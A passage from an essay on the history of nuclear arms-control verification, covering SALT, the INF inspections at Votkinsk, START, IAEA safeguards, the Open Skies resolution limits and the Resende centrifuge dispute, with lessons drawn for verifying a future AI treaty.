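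The SALT I negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. Satellite photographs showed silos, which take months to dig, but not missiles in a warehouse or warheads inside a nose cone. SALT I therefore did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both countries went on to put several on a single missile. An AI agreement that limited only the size of data centres could similarly push competition into better training methods, which satellites cannot detect.

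SALT I also obliged each side not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A provision of a later treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, gave the Verifier a much better look without putting anyone on the ground. On request, a country had six hours to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a chosen base and display the missiles and their launchers outside, where they had to stay in view until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, for at most three years.

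### The INF Treaty and the factory gate at Votkinsk

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had accepted intrusive on-site checks in principle in October 1986, around the time of the Reykjavik summit, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The change came from Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in 1985 and wanted an agreement, rather than from any new invention. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that the Reagan administration had proposed abolishing these missiles partly to win support in Congress for new weapons, and that the Soviet Union's agreement six years later came as a surprise.

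The treaty gave each side four kinds of access:

- **Initial inspections** of the listed bases and support sites, to check the declared numbers. A Soviet official counted 108 American inspections in the first six weeks, as Harahan reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.
- **Short-notice inspections**, 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five, or 185 in all. The team named the site only after landing in the country.
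- **Observation of destruction**, as each side cut up, burned or blew up its missiles.
- **Resident monitoring** of one factory in each country for 13 years, with up to 30 inspectors at a time.

The short-notice visits covered only listed sites and excluded missile factories. American negotiators had wanted the right to inspect almost anywhere, but dropped the idea in 1987. They said a complete ban needed less checking, but American officials and defence contractors had also begun to worry about having Soviet inspectors in their own plants. Before the first Soviet inspectors arrived, American staff rehearsed what to do if one asked to defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

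The resident American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk, in the Urals, because its factory had made the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. One stage of the SS-25 looked similar to an SS-20 stage from outside, and an SS-20 could have left the plant in an SS-25 canister. The United States had no equivalent factory, so the Soviet inspectors watched a former missile plant at Magna, Utah. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner to measure vehicles, while the Soviet team had four cameras and a striped pole.

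Under the INF Treaty, neither the American nor the Soviet inspectors could enter the factory they were monitoring. They patrolled the fence and checked what came out, and at Votkinsk any railcar shorter than 14 metres passed unopened. A nurse on the American team recalled that inspectors had to request permission a day ahead to leave their compound and always had an escort. Even from the gate, however, the Americans would see how many SS-25 missiles the plant shipped, although the treaty did not limit SS-25s.

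### The dispute over X-rays

To see inside a closed canister, the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan. An image of the whole missile would have exposed much of its design, so the two governments spent part of their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, on what the machine could photograph:

1. The image covered the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other.
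2. It showed only the top and bottom edges of the missile. A band 139 centimetres wide through the middle stayed out of the picture.
3. The edges showed where the motor casing began to curve at each end. This gave the stage's length, enough to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20.
4. The Soviet side could shield the rest of the missile, and both sides read radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone.
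5. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while their hosts watched, and start again.

Ten weeks later, Soviet officials still had objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about the missile's solid fuel and about which design details the scans might reveal. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to have it scanned. Both sides watched it for eight days in a building at the gate. Harahan recounts that the plant then moved it out, and that two more missiles left the same day without an X-ray.

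The Americans still had some means of checking. The Soviet side opened the first canister, and Lifflander's team saw by torchlight that the missile had three stages, while an SS-20 had two. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning began before the end of March.

Both accounts are by Americans, so they give the Soviet reasons only second-hand. Still, the episode suggests that a detailed written agreement is not enough to prevent disputes. The memorandum specified the image to the centimetre and provided for storing it permanently at the gate, yet Soviet officials soon raised concerns about the tapes. An AI agreement could lead to similar disputes over the logs and sensor readings that a Verifier keeps.

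Inspectors used a simpler test at SS-25 bases, where they again worried that a canister might hide an SS-20, which carried three warheads instead of one. They measured neutrons from outside the closed canister and compared them with a reference measurement. If the readings differed by more than 50 per cent, the Prover had to open the canister, Harahan explains. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings. The Prover could keep most of its missiles covered but couldn't know in advance which one it would have to show.

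### START and New START

The INF Treaty had tested inspections on missiles that both sides were giving up. START, signed in 1991, extended them to the long-range missiles and bombers that each side was keeping. It allowed up to 15 inspections a year to check declared data and 10 to check warheads on missiles, plus further visits for other purposes. It also let American inspectors stay at Votkinsk.

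START reduced how much each side had to reveal by counting warheads indirectly. The treaty (text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor) assigned each existing type of missile an agreed number of warheads, and each new type the most it had carried in a flight test. Inspectors then only had to confirm that a chosen missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type.

New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. The number isn't directly comparable with START's, because one visit could now cover what had previously taken two and there were fewer sites to check. Inspectors also learned more than before about how many warheads each missile actually carried. The host declared the number for each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on it, which the host could keep covered.

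American monitors left Votkinsk when START expired in December 2009, under arrangements that the two governments had set out in a text published by Scoop. Soviet monitoring in Utah had ended years earlier, and Russia disliked that only the Americans were still monitoring. Inspections had begun to grow less intrusive, with both governments' consent, while the two countries were still negotiating new reductions.

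### The IAEA before and after Iraq

IAEA inspections rest on a different arrangement, in which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and accept inspectors from an international body rather than a rival. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, a state declared its nuclear material and the IAEA checked the accounts at agreed points inside declared plants. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but doing so amounted to an accusation. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

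*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In the worst case, inspectors discovered in 1991, after the Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. The discovery persuaded governments to allow inspectors much more access, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that each state can adopt alongside its existing agreement. About 140 states have brought it into force.

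A state that adopts the protocol declares much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. The IAEA can then make short-notice visits, known as complementary access, to places it does not routinely inspect.

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | To check that nothing there is undeclared | Look around, wipe surfaces for traces, measure radiation, apply seals |
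| Mines, uranium stores and some waste sites | The same | Look, take samples, measure radiation, count items, read records of the material |
| Closed nuclear plants | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a declared site |
| Declared research laboratories and equipment factories | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the declarations | Look, wipe surfaces, measure radiation, read relevant production and shipping records |
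| Any other place the IAEA names | The same | Take environmental samples first; look and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open |

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons and a list of planned activities. Inspectors already on a nuclear site for another inspection can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The state can send escorts, provided they don't delay the visit. When the IAEA has a question about a declaration, it usually has to let the state explain before asking for access, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

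A state can ask for managed access on three grounds: to stop knowledge useful for making weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. It may cover equipment, clear screens, set a route or restrict instruments, and it can list in advance where it expects to do so. But the limits must still let the IAEA credibly establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a state can't admit inspectors to a laboratory, a factory or an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as letting it take samples at an adjacent location.

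This is the most developed model for the hardest part of the running example, finding training runs that nobody declared, but it transfers imperfectly. An inspector who wipes a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone, without reading any documents. An AI training run leaves no such physical residue. Its operator could stop the job and delete the files within minutes, so an inspection at 24 hours' notice would be useless unless sealed recording equipment had already been running.

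The protocol also places the fewest constraints on the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, which chose their own terms. The United States reserved the right to keep inspectors away from anything of direct national security significance. The two governments most likely to be Provers in an AI treaty have therefore never accepted full complementary access.

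### Counting the clauses

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, using a dataset compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

| Finding | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from an international institution | 4.9 per cent | 47.4 per cent |
| Clauses against interfering with national technical means | 10 | 0 |
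| Clauses against concealment | 7 | 0 |

In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give only percentages for the inspectors. If those percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, inspectors not sent by the parties must have handled 3 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties and 18 of the 38 in multilateral ones. The researchers also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

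The pattern is strong enough to guide a treaty drafter, who can let two states inspect each other but would need an institution for a hundred. It is weaker evidence about what states will tolerate, because the dataset counts clauses, not visits made or secrets revealed. The INF provision that allowed 185 short-notice inspections might count once, the same as a right that nobody ever used. Later treaties also borrow from earlier ones, so the 99 mechanisms aren't independent decisions. And because the dataset covers only signed treaties, it leaves out negotiations in which the demand for access helped prevent an agreement, such as those over a comprehensive test ban in 1963.

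Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states rarely use their right to demand a check on another country, called a challenge inspection, if the suspected country has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### The retreat

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Russia later developed and deployed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, since they covered only listed sites, but Russia no longer had to plan around them.

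New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to Ritter (2022), a former inspector at Votkinsk, Russia formally barred them in August 2022, complaining that the United States was denying its inspectors equal access. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia also suspended its part in the treaty's information exchange. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

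Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August, when that period would have ended, there was no dialogue, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*,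 2026), but a shared statement of that kind does not provide for inspections.

The IAEA still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspections have declined most sharply where two rivals inspected each other, the arrangement a US-China agreement on AI would most resemble.

### Trust, technology or alarm

| Step | Trust | Technology | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
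| Limited test ban, 1963 | Low | Sensors could cover everything except underground tests | Cuban missile crisis |
| SALT I, 1972 | Low | Satellites made inspectors unnecessary for counting launchers | Cost and danger of the arms race |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Rising under Gorbachev | Helpful, but CargoScan arrived after the treaty | New missiles in Europe |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Shaken by Iraq | Better analysis of tiny samples | Iraq's secret programme |
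| End of inspections, 2020–26 | Collapsing | No loss of capability | Pandemic, then war in Ukraine |

Technology often determined the form of access, but it can't explain why inspections receded, since the instruments worked as well in 2023 as in 2011. Alarm explains why governments negotiated, but the war in Ukraine also alarmed them, and it helped keep inspectors from returning after the pandemic. Alarm seems to increase access when governments blame weak inspections for it, as they did after Iraq, and to reduce access when they blame each other.

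It is harder to tell whether trust leads to arms control or results from it. Perkovich recalls the old joke that arms control is possible only when relations are good enough not to need it, and responds that arms control and good relations can improve each other. The experience at Votkinsk supports this view, because inspectors and hosts who had worked together for nearly two years kept a tense dispute from becoming a crisis. But we can't determine how much trust a first agreement needs from only five steps, each with several causes.

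Baker's more practical lesson is that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. Baker also reports no known major failure of those systems, though an undetected violation would not be counted. For AI, this history favours starting with a modest measure, such as counting chips at declared sites, and agreeing in advance how to add to it. A serious AI accident might lead Washington and Beijing to negotiate quickly. If the talks went as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two governments would first agree on whatever they could already check from outside.

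## A negotiated limit: image resolution in the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly over and photograph any part of one another's territory. It protected secrets by setting a numerical limit on image resolution, whereas most arms control treaties protect them by keeping inspectors out of certain places.

### From Eisenhower's offer to the treaty of 1992

At a summit in Geneva in 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of all their military installations and then photograph each other's from the air, according to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it as an "espionage plot". The US State Department's Office of the Historian describes the refusal as a continuation of the Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections in any form.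 The flights would also have shown that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared, a weakness it had good reason to hide. The United States photographed Soviet territory anyway, with U-2 spy planes from 1956 and later with satellites.

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989, partly to test how far the new Soviet openness went, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Open Skies Treaty*. On Canada's advice, he offered it to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact instead of to Moscow alone, according to the official history by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle that year. But Soviet negotiators resisted opening the whole country until November 1991, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993).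 Twenty-five states signed the treaty in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, but the treaty did not take effect until 2002.

Each member had to accept flights up to a yearly quota. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal.

### What 30 centimetres shows and hides

The Government of Canada's text of the treaty, *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects at which a picture still shows them as separate. A smaller figure means a sharper picture, so the limits restrict how much detail a picture may show. *Open Skies*, by Allentuck of Brookhaven National Laboratory, compares the agreed limits with the two sides' opening positions. A dash means that Allentuck gives no figure.

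| Sensor | NATO's proposal | Soviet proposal | Agreed limit | Cells along an 8-metre truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 7.5 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm | 27 |
| Video cameras | – | – | 30 cm | 27 |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | – | 50 cm | 16 |
| Radar | 3 m | 10 m | 3 m | 3 |

The last column shows the truck's length divided by the agreed limit. If the truck is 2.5 metres wide, a film camera at the limit covers it with about 27 × 8 resolution cells, or a little over 200. That is enough to make out the cab and load bed and to tell the truck from a tank. Radar at its limit covers the truck with about three cells in a single row. An analyst would see a bright spot and might guess it was a large metal object, but could not tell what kind. Two trucks parked side by side might merge into one spot, because the treaty equates the 3-metre limit with the ability to separate two reflectors 5 metres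 apart. However, radar works at night and through cloud. An infrared scanner records heat, so it might show whether the truck's engine had been running.

The negotiators wanted members to be able to recognise major military equipment. The US government's letter submitting the treaty to the Senate, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of telling a tank from a truck. Allentuck adds that a resolution of 30 centimetres would also distinguish two American tanks, the M1 and the M60, which differ in size and shape. It would not distinguish many of the Russian models, which look alike, or different kinds of artillery piece. At NATO's figure of 7.5 centimetres, the same truck would have filled more than 3,500 cells, enough to show fittings that distinguish one model from another.

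The Soviet figure prevailed for cameras and NATO's for radar, but neither result was simply a concession. Radars with a resolution of 1 metre already existed, and the United States did not want Russia flying one over North America. Western export controls also covered the best radars, and NATO had agreed early on that every member should have access to equally good sensors. The Americans therefore had to settle for equipment they were willing to sell to everyone.

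Some sensors were too revealing at any setting. All the participants agreed to ban equipment for intercepting radio and other signals. NATO wanted to allow air samplers, which might have picked up traces from a weapons plant, but failed to win agreement.

### How members enforced the limit

A limit on sharpness is only useful if the state being photographed, the Prover, can be sure that the Verifier's camera obeys it. The treaty's annexes, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, set out the procedure:

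1. Before a type of aircraft made its first treaty flight, its owner invited the other members to examine it. Up to 40 experts, at most four from any one state, could spend three eight-hour days on the ground with the aircraft. The owner had to open panels and compartments if they needed to see behind them.
2. The aircraft then flew over a calibration target, a set of black and white bars of different widths laid out on the ground. The narrowest bar that showed up separately on the film gave the camera's resolution at that height, and from this the experts worked out the lowest height at which it could operate.
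3. When the aircraft arrived for a mission, up to ten of the Prover's inspectors had eight hours to check that nobody had changed or added anything. They could use X-rays, ultrasound and a video probe. They could also demand a test flight of up to two hours over another target.
4. During the mission the Prover had at least two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus a monitor at each sensor control station. They could walk around the aircraft, watch the instruments and listen to the radio.
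5. The crew could not transmit pictures from the air. Both sides watched the film go into sealed containers, and each could observe the other developing it. The Prover received a copy, and any other member could buy one.

The minimum height follows from simple optics. The smallest detail a camera can separate grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the ground, so

lowest permitted height ≈ test height × 30 cm ÷ narrowest bar visible

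If a camera can separate bars 20 centimetres wide from 2,000 metres, it must stay above 3,000 metres. A monitor on board can check compliance by reading the altimeter. If bad weather forces the aircraft lower, the Prover can order the crew to stop using that camera. Radar resolution hardly depends on height, so inspectors who doubt a radar can only forbid its use.

Russia still feared that a visiting aircraft might carry something hidden, so it insisted that the Prover have the right to supply the aircraft. Allentuck recounts that the United States objected at first but then agreed. The Verifier now had to worry that its host had weakened the cameras, so the treaty let it inspect them and demand a test flight. Two states installing monitoring equipment in each other's data centres would face the same dispute over who should build it.

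The Verifier had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving and then wait another 24 hours after submitting its route. The Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that this gave the Prover time to suspend sensitive activities, although the Prover could not close any part of its territory to the flight. The Pentagon ran a programme to warn sensitive American sites before foreign aircraft passed over. Allentuck concludes that an Open Skies flight gave something closer to a glimpse than an examination, and was very unlikely to find an unknown military activity unless other intelligence had suggested where to look.

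Fixing the resolution limit in advance also made it easier to hide things from the cameras. The United States at first opposed sharing pictures with the Warsaw Pact, arguing that its members would learn what the cameras could see and improve their camouflage. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observes that this argument no longer held once the treaty specified the sensors, since any member could then calculate what would be visible without seeing any pictures.

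The committee also found that the treaty gave the Prover's monitors no means short of force to stop the aircraft from leaving with the pictures if they believed the crew had misused a sensor.

### The disputes and the withdrawals

Members flew under these rules for nearly two decades. The United States flew over Russia almost three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). In 2014, Ukraine invited extra flights to help watch its border with Russia.

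In 2016 Russia asked to use digital cameras on one of its aircraft. Critics said the cameras would let Russia gather more precise intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). Supporters could reply that the treaty had always provided for new equipment and that its 30-centimetre limit applied to digital cameras as much as to film. The limit did restrict sharpness, but digital pictures are also easier to copy, combine and search by computer, which it did not cover. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify another Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then approved it within days.

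Disputes over where aircraft could fly did more damage. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said a Polish aircraft had flown back and forth over the region in 2014 and disrupted civil air traffic. The United States called the limit a violation and restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in response.

Another dispute concerned a clause that kept aircraft at least 10 kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. Russia had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, so it refused flights close to them. Nearly every other member still considered them part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty, and so held that the clause did not apply. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in protest, and the resulting deadlock over quotas prevented regular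 flights throughout 2018. In 2019 Russia also refused to allow an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, citing safety.

American officials accused Russia of using its flights to photograph infrastructure that it might attack in a war. The treaty allowed the pictures to be used only for its own purposes, but nobody could check how a country's military used them. Defenders of the treaty replied that it was designed to open each country's entire territory to observation, and that the United States and its allies were taking the same kind of pictures of Russia.

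President Donald Trump gave the required six months' notice in May 2020, blaming Russian violations, and the United States left on 22 November. David Koplow, a specialist in treaty law, called the decision "misguided" in a post introduced by Krepon (2020), *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, and questioned whether a president could withdraw from a treaty over Congress's objections. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to the United States. Russia did not get those guarantees, and President Vladimir Putin signed the law on withdrawal in June 2021, as Isachenkov (2021) reported in *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*. Russia's exit took effect that December.

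The treaty still has 32 members, according to the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts its meetings. Most of them are friendly countries with the right to photograph one another. A Belarusian diplomat said in BelTA's *MFA* (2025) that the two withdrawals had reduced the territory covered by the treaty by 80 per cent. Belarus remains a member but has no observation aircraft. When it asked Germany and Romania about using one, they replied that the political situation made such talks impossible.

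### What commercial satellites changed

In 1992 a government without spy satellites had few ways of getting a picture of a foreign army base at 30-centimetre resolution. The chief American negotiator told the Senate committee that such countries would gain the most from the treaty. By 2014 a private company had a satellite in orbit that could take pictures at 31-centimetre resolution, and governments could order them without notifying the photographed state or letting it inspect the camera.

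Cheap satellite pictures weakened both the case for the treaty and the main objection to it. If Russia could buy a picture of an American power station, the United States lost little by letting a Russian aircraft take one. A flight could still add a picture from below high cloud, or from an angle or at a time that suited the Verifier.

The treaty also gave its members a right to the pictures, a right that no satellite company could sell them because companies have to obey their own governments. In March 2025, for example, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures that it had been supplying. Both sides in an Open Skies flight watched the film being developed and kept copies, so neither could easily claim that the other had forged it. A government could show these pictures to its allies without revealing how good its own satellites were.

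### Why a number worked

Disagreements over whether a camera met the 30-centimetre limit never permanently divided the members. Anyone could lay painted bars on an airfield and fly over them, and experts from rival states would reach the same result from the film. The rules on routes were much easier to dispute. In 1993, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned about a clause that prohibited aircraft from circling a point, because a determined state could fly a nearly circular ellipse and argue that the clause didn't cover it.

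Testing was also acceptable because it revealed little about the Verifier's own technology. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members, so letting a rival X-ray the camera exposed no secret design. An AI agreement that relied on classified monitoring equipment would lose this advantage.

The running example's computation threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is also a numerical limit, but what it means in practice will change faster than the resolution limit. An 8-metre truck takes up the same 27 cells however good cameras become, whereas better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The Open Skies members could revise their sensor rules without amending the treaty, but only if no member objected. A similar veto in an AI agreement could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

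Blurring a photograph removes fine detail everywhere, so the Prover can predict what will be hidden. Like a resolution limit, a cap on how many bits an AI monitoring device may send out would be easy to test, but a very short message can still carry a valuable idea.

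## A case of shielding: Brazil's centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil let inspectors look closely at some of the equipment in a new uranium plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, but hid the centrifuges behind panels. This was the opposite of the Open Skies approach, which let cameras photograph a whole country but only in coarse detail.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90. A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving slightly richer gas near the centre. One machine does very little enrichment, so a plant connects many of them with pipes into groups called cascades. A machine's output depends on how long its rotor is and how fast it can spin without breaking, which in turn depend on materials and bearings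 that take years to perfect. A competitor who learned these details could sell enriched uranium more cheaply, and a government could use them to build a plant for enriching bomb material that was smaller and easier to hide.

### The dispute step by step

The IAEA and ABACC both inspect Brazil's nuclear plants. Brazil and Argentina set up ABACC in 1991, after both had given up secret nuclear programmes aimed partly at each other. According to ABACC (2003), the IAEA proposed a way of inspecting Resende in January 2003 and added broader conditions in April. ABACC then worked out its own approach with Brazil, based on "perimeter control", which meant watching what went in and out. A group of outside experts asked for additional measures, and Brazil accepted them. By April 2004 ABACC's inspectors were satisfied, but the IAEA's were not.

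1. **April 2004.** IAEA inspectors arrived to find parts of the plant covered. They could monitor uranium arriving and leaving but could not see many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil's foreign ministry said it wanted to give inspectors effective control of the uranium while protecting "technological secrets", as Agência Brasil (2004) reported.
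2. **The IAEA's request.** The agency wanted to see the centrifuges. It was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), and it asked for similar access elsewhere.
3. **September.** Brazil offered to lower the panels, which were about two metres high, just enough to show the pipes running to and from the machines.
4. **19 October.** Inspectors saw pipes and valves. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission said the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access".
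5. **16–18 November.** The IAEA and ABACC tested a method that used photographs to check the layout of the first cascade. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) records that it let them verify the design "without visual access to the centrifuges".
6. **25 November.** The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections", according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

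Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes the apparent compromise, relying on a trade newsletter. Brazil could cover the bearings in the first module, a block of four cascades, but had to redesign the machines' casings for later modules. Inspectors also wiped surfaces for traces of uranium and watched workers pour the concrete bases for future centrifuges. The IAEA supplied four cameras, and two of them went up temporarily at the station where uranium enters and leaves the cascades. Brazil began testing the plant with uranium gas in February 2005.

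### Checking the plant by weight

Enrichment sorts uranium but does not create or destroy it, so everything that goes in must come out as product or waste, apart from a little that sticks in the equipment. If a plant makes 4 per cent product and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste,

feed ÷ product = (4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 9

Each kilogram of product therefore needs 9 kilograms of feed and leaves 8 kilograms of waste.

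| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 900 kg | 0.711 per cent | 6.4 kg |
| Product | 100 kg | 4 per cent | 4.0 kg |
| Waste | 800 kg | 0.3 per cent | 2.4 kg |

Suppose the operator secretly removes 5 kilograms of product. The cylinders leaving the plant would then weigh 5 kilograms too little. The operator could make up the weight with 5 kilograms of old waste, but samples would show that about 0.19 kilograms of uranium-235 was still missing, or 3 per cent of what went in. To hide the theft, the operator would have to defeat both the weighing and the sampling, and inspectors can do both checks without knowing anything about the centrifuges.

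Palmer and Milhollin (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, object that some uranium always gets stuck in a plant, and that at Resende the unexplained amount could be considerable. They expected the plant's capacity to reach 100,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment work) a year by 2010. To enrich uranium to 4 per cent, a plant of that size would take in about 170 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 1,200 kilograms of uranium-235. They assume that a bomb needs about 15 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over 1 per cent of that amount. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their errors well below 1 per cent to notice the loss of one bomb's worth over a year. That is difficult but not hopeless, and more frequent checks would make it easier.

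### What the scales miss

Palmer and Milhollin worry more about uranium that never appears in the accounts. If the operator connects a hidden supply behind the panels and feeds in an extra 90 kilograms, it gets 10 kilograms of undeclared product, and the declared 900 kilograms still balance. The inspectors would believe that the machines were less efficient than they were. Brazil did not have to enrich any particular amount, so a low output would not look like a violation.

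The operator could also rearrange the pipes to make bomb material. Reactor fuel is a good starting point because most of the enrichment work is already done. Palmer and Milhollin estimate that one bomb takes about 3,500 units of this work, of which more than 2,000 go into reaching 3.5 per cent. A cascade with a capacity of 20,000 units a year, their assumption for the first one at Resende, could do the rest in under four weeks if it stayed as efficient after the change. A yearly material balance would therefore come much too late to give warning.

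American laboratories had studied what a visit to the centrifuge hall would add. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) assesses, for each step of cheating at a planned plant in Ohio, whether access to the hall was relevant to detecting it. The table combines these assessments with what perimeter checks can do.

| Way of cheating | Weights, samples and cameras at the perimeter | Access to the hall |
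|---|---|---|
| Removing declared uranium | The balance fails to close | Adds little |
| Making extra reactor-grade uranium from hidden feed | The declared balance still closes | May reveal hidden feed points or cylinders, but the enriching itself looks normal |
| Rearranging cascades to make bomb material | May miss it until the material leaves | May reveal altered pipes or unusual radiation |

This supports Brazil's offer to some extent. The pipes show how the machines are connected, which is what an inspector needs to know, and most of the design secrets are inside the machines. But seeing some of the pipes doesn't rule out another pipe behind the panels. Even with a full view, inspectors would not know how much each centrifuge could separate, because the IAEA did not measure it. Squassoni and Fite attribute this weakness to the agency's standard approach for such plants.

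### The Hexapartite compromise

That standard approach came out of a similar dispute in Europe. A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that when inspectors first asked to enter the centrifuge hall at Almelo, in the Netherlands, the operators refused. The inspectors could work outside the hall, but from there they couldn't give any assurance that the plant wasn't enriching uranium to higher levels.

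The Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together Australia, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, along with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) found that disagreements, particularly over access, had already delayed a common approach for more than a decade. Even the three countries that jointly owned Almelo's technology disagreed, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

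The approach that emerged in 1983 allowed "limited frequency unannounced access" to the halls of plants declared to enrich to 5 per cent or less. Inspectors mostly worked outside, but a few times a year they could demand to enter the halls with instruments to check for higher enrichment. The operator had about two hours to cover anything sensitive, which is long enough to hide a design but probably too short to remove the pipes and gas of a forbidden cascade. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough to shield its machines, so it wanted permanent panels.

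Gordon and colleagues also considered keeping inspectors out of the hall. Plant staff would carry a sealed instrument through it while the inspector waited outside, tracking the instrument's position and receiving its readings. Staff would not need time to cover the machines, so the check could start without warning. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the most technically difficult and might not be practicable.

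The Hexapartite members settled the question of access largely by political compromise, according to a Belfer Center summary of Walker's research. Their approach is therefore weaker evidence that a few visits are technically sufficient than its long use might suggest. It is better evidence that governments with valuable centrifuge secrets could accept foreign inspectors in the hall, though most of those governments were allies and all had helped write the rules.

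### Why Brazil covered the machines

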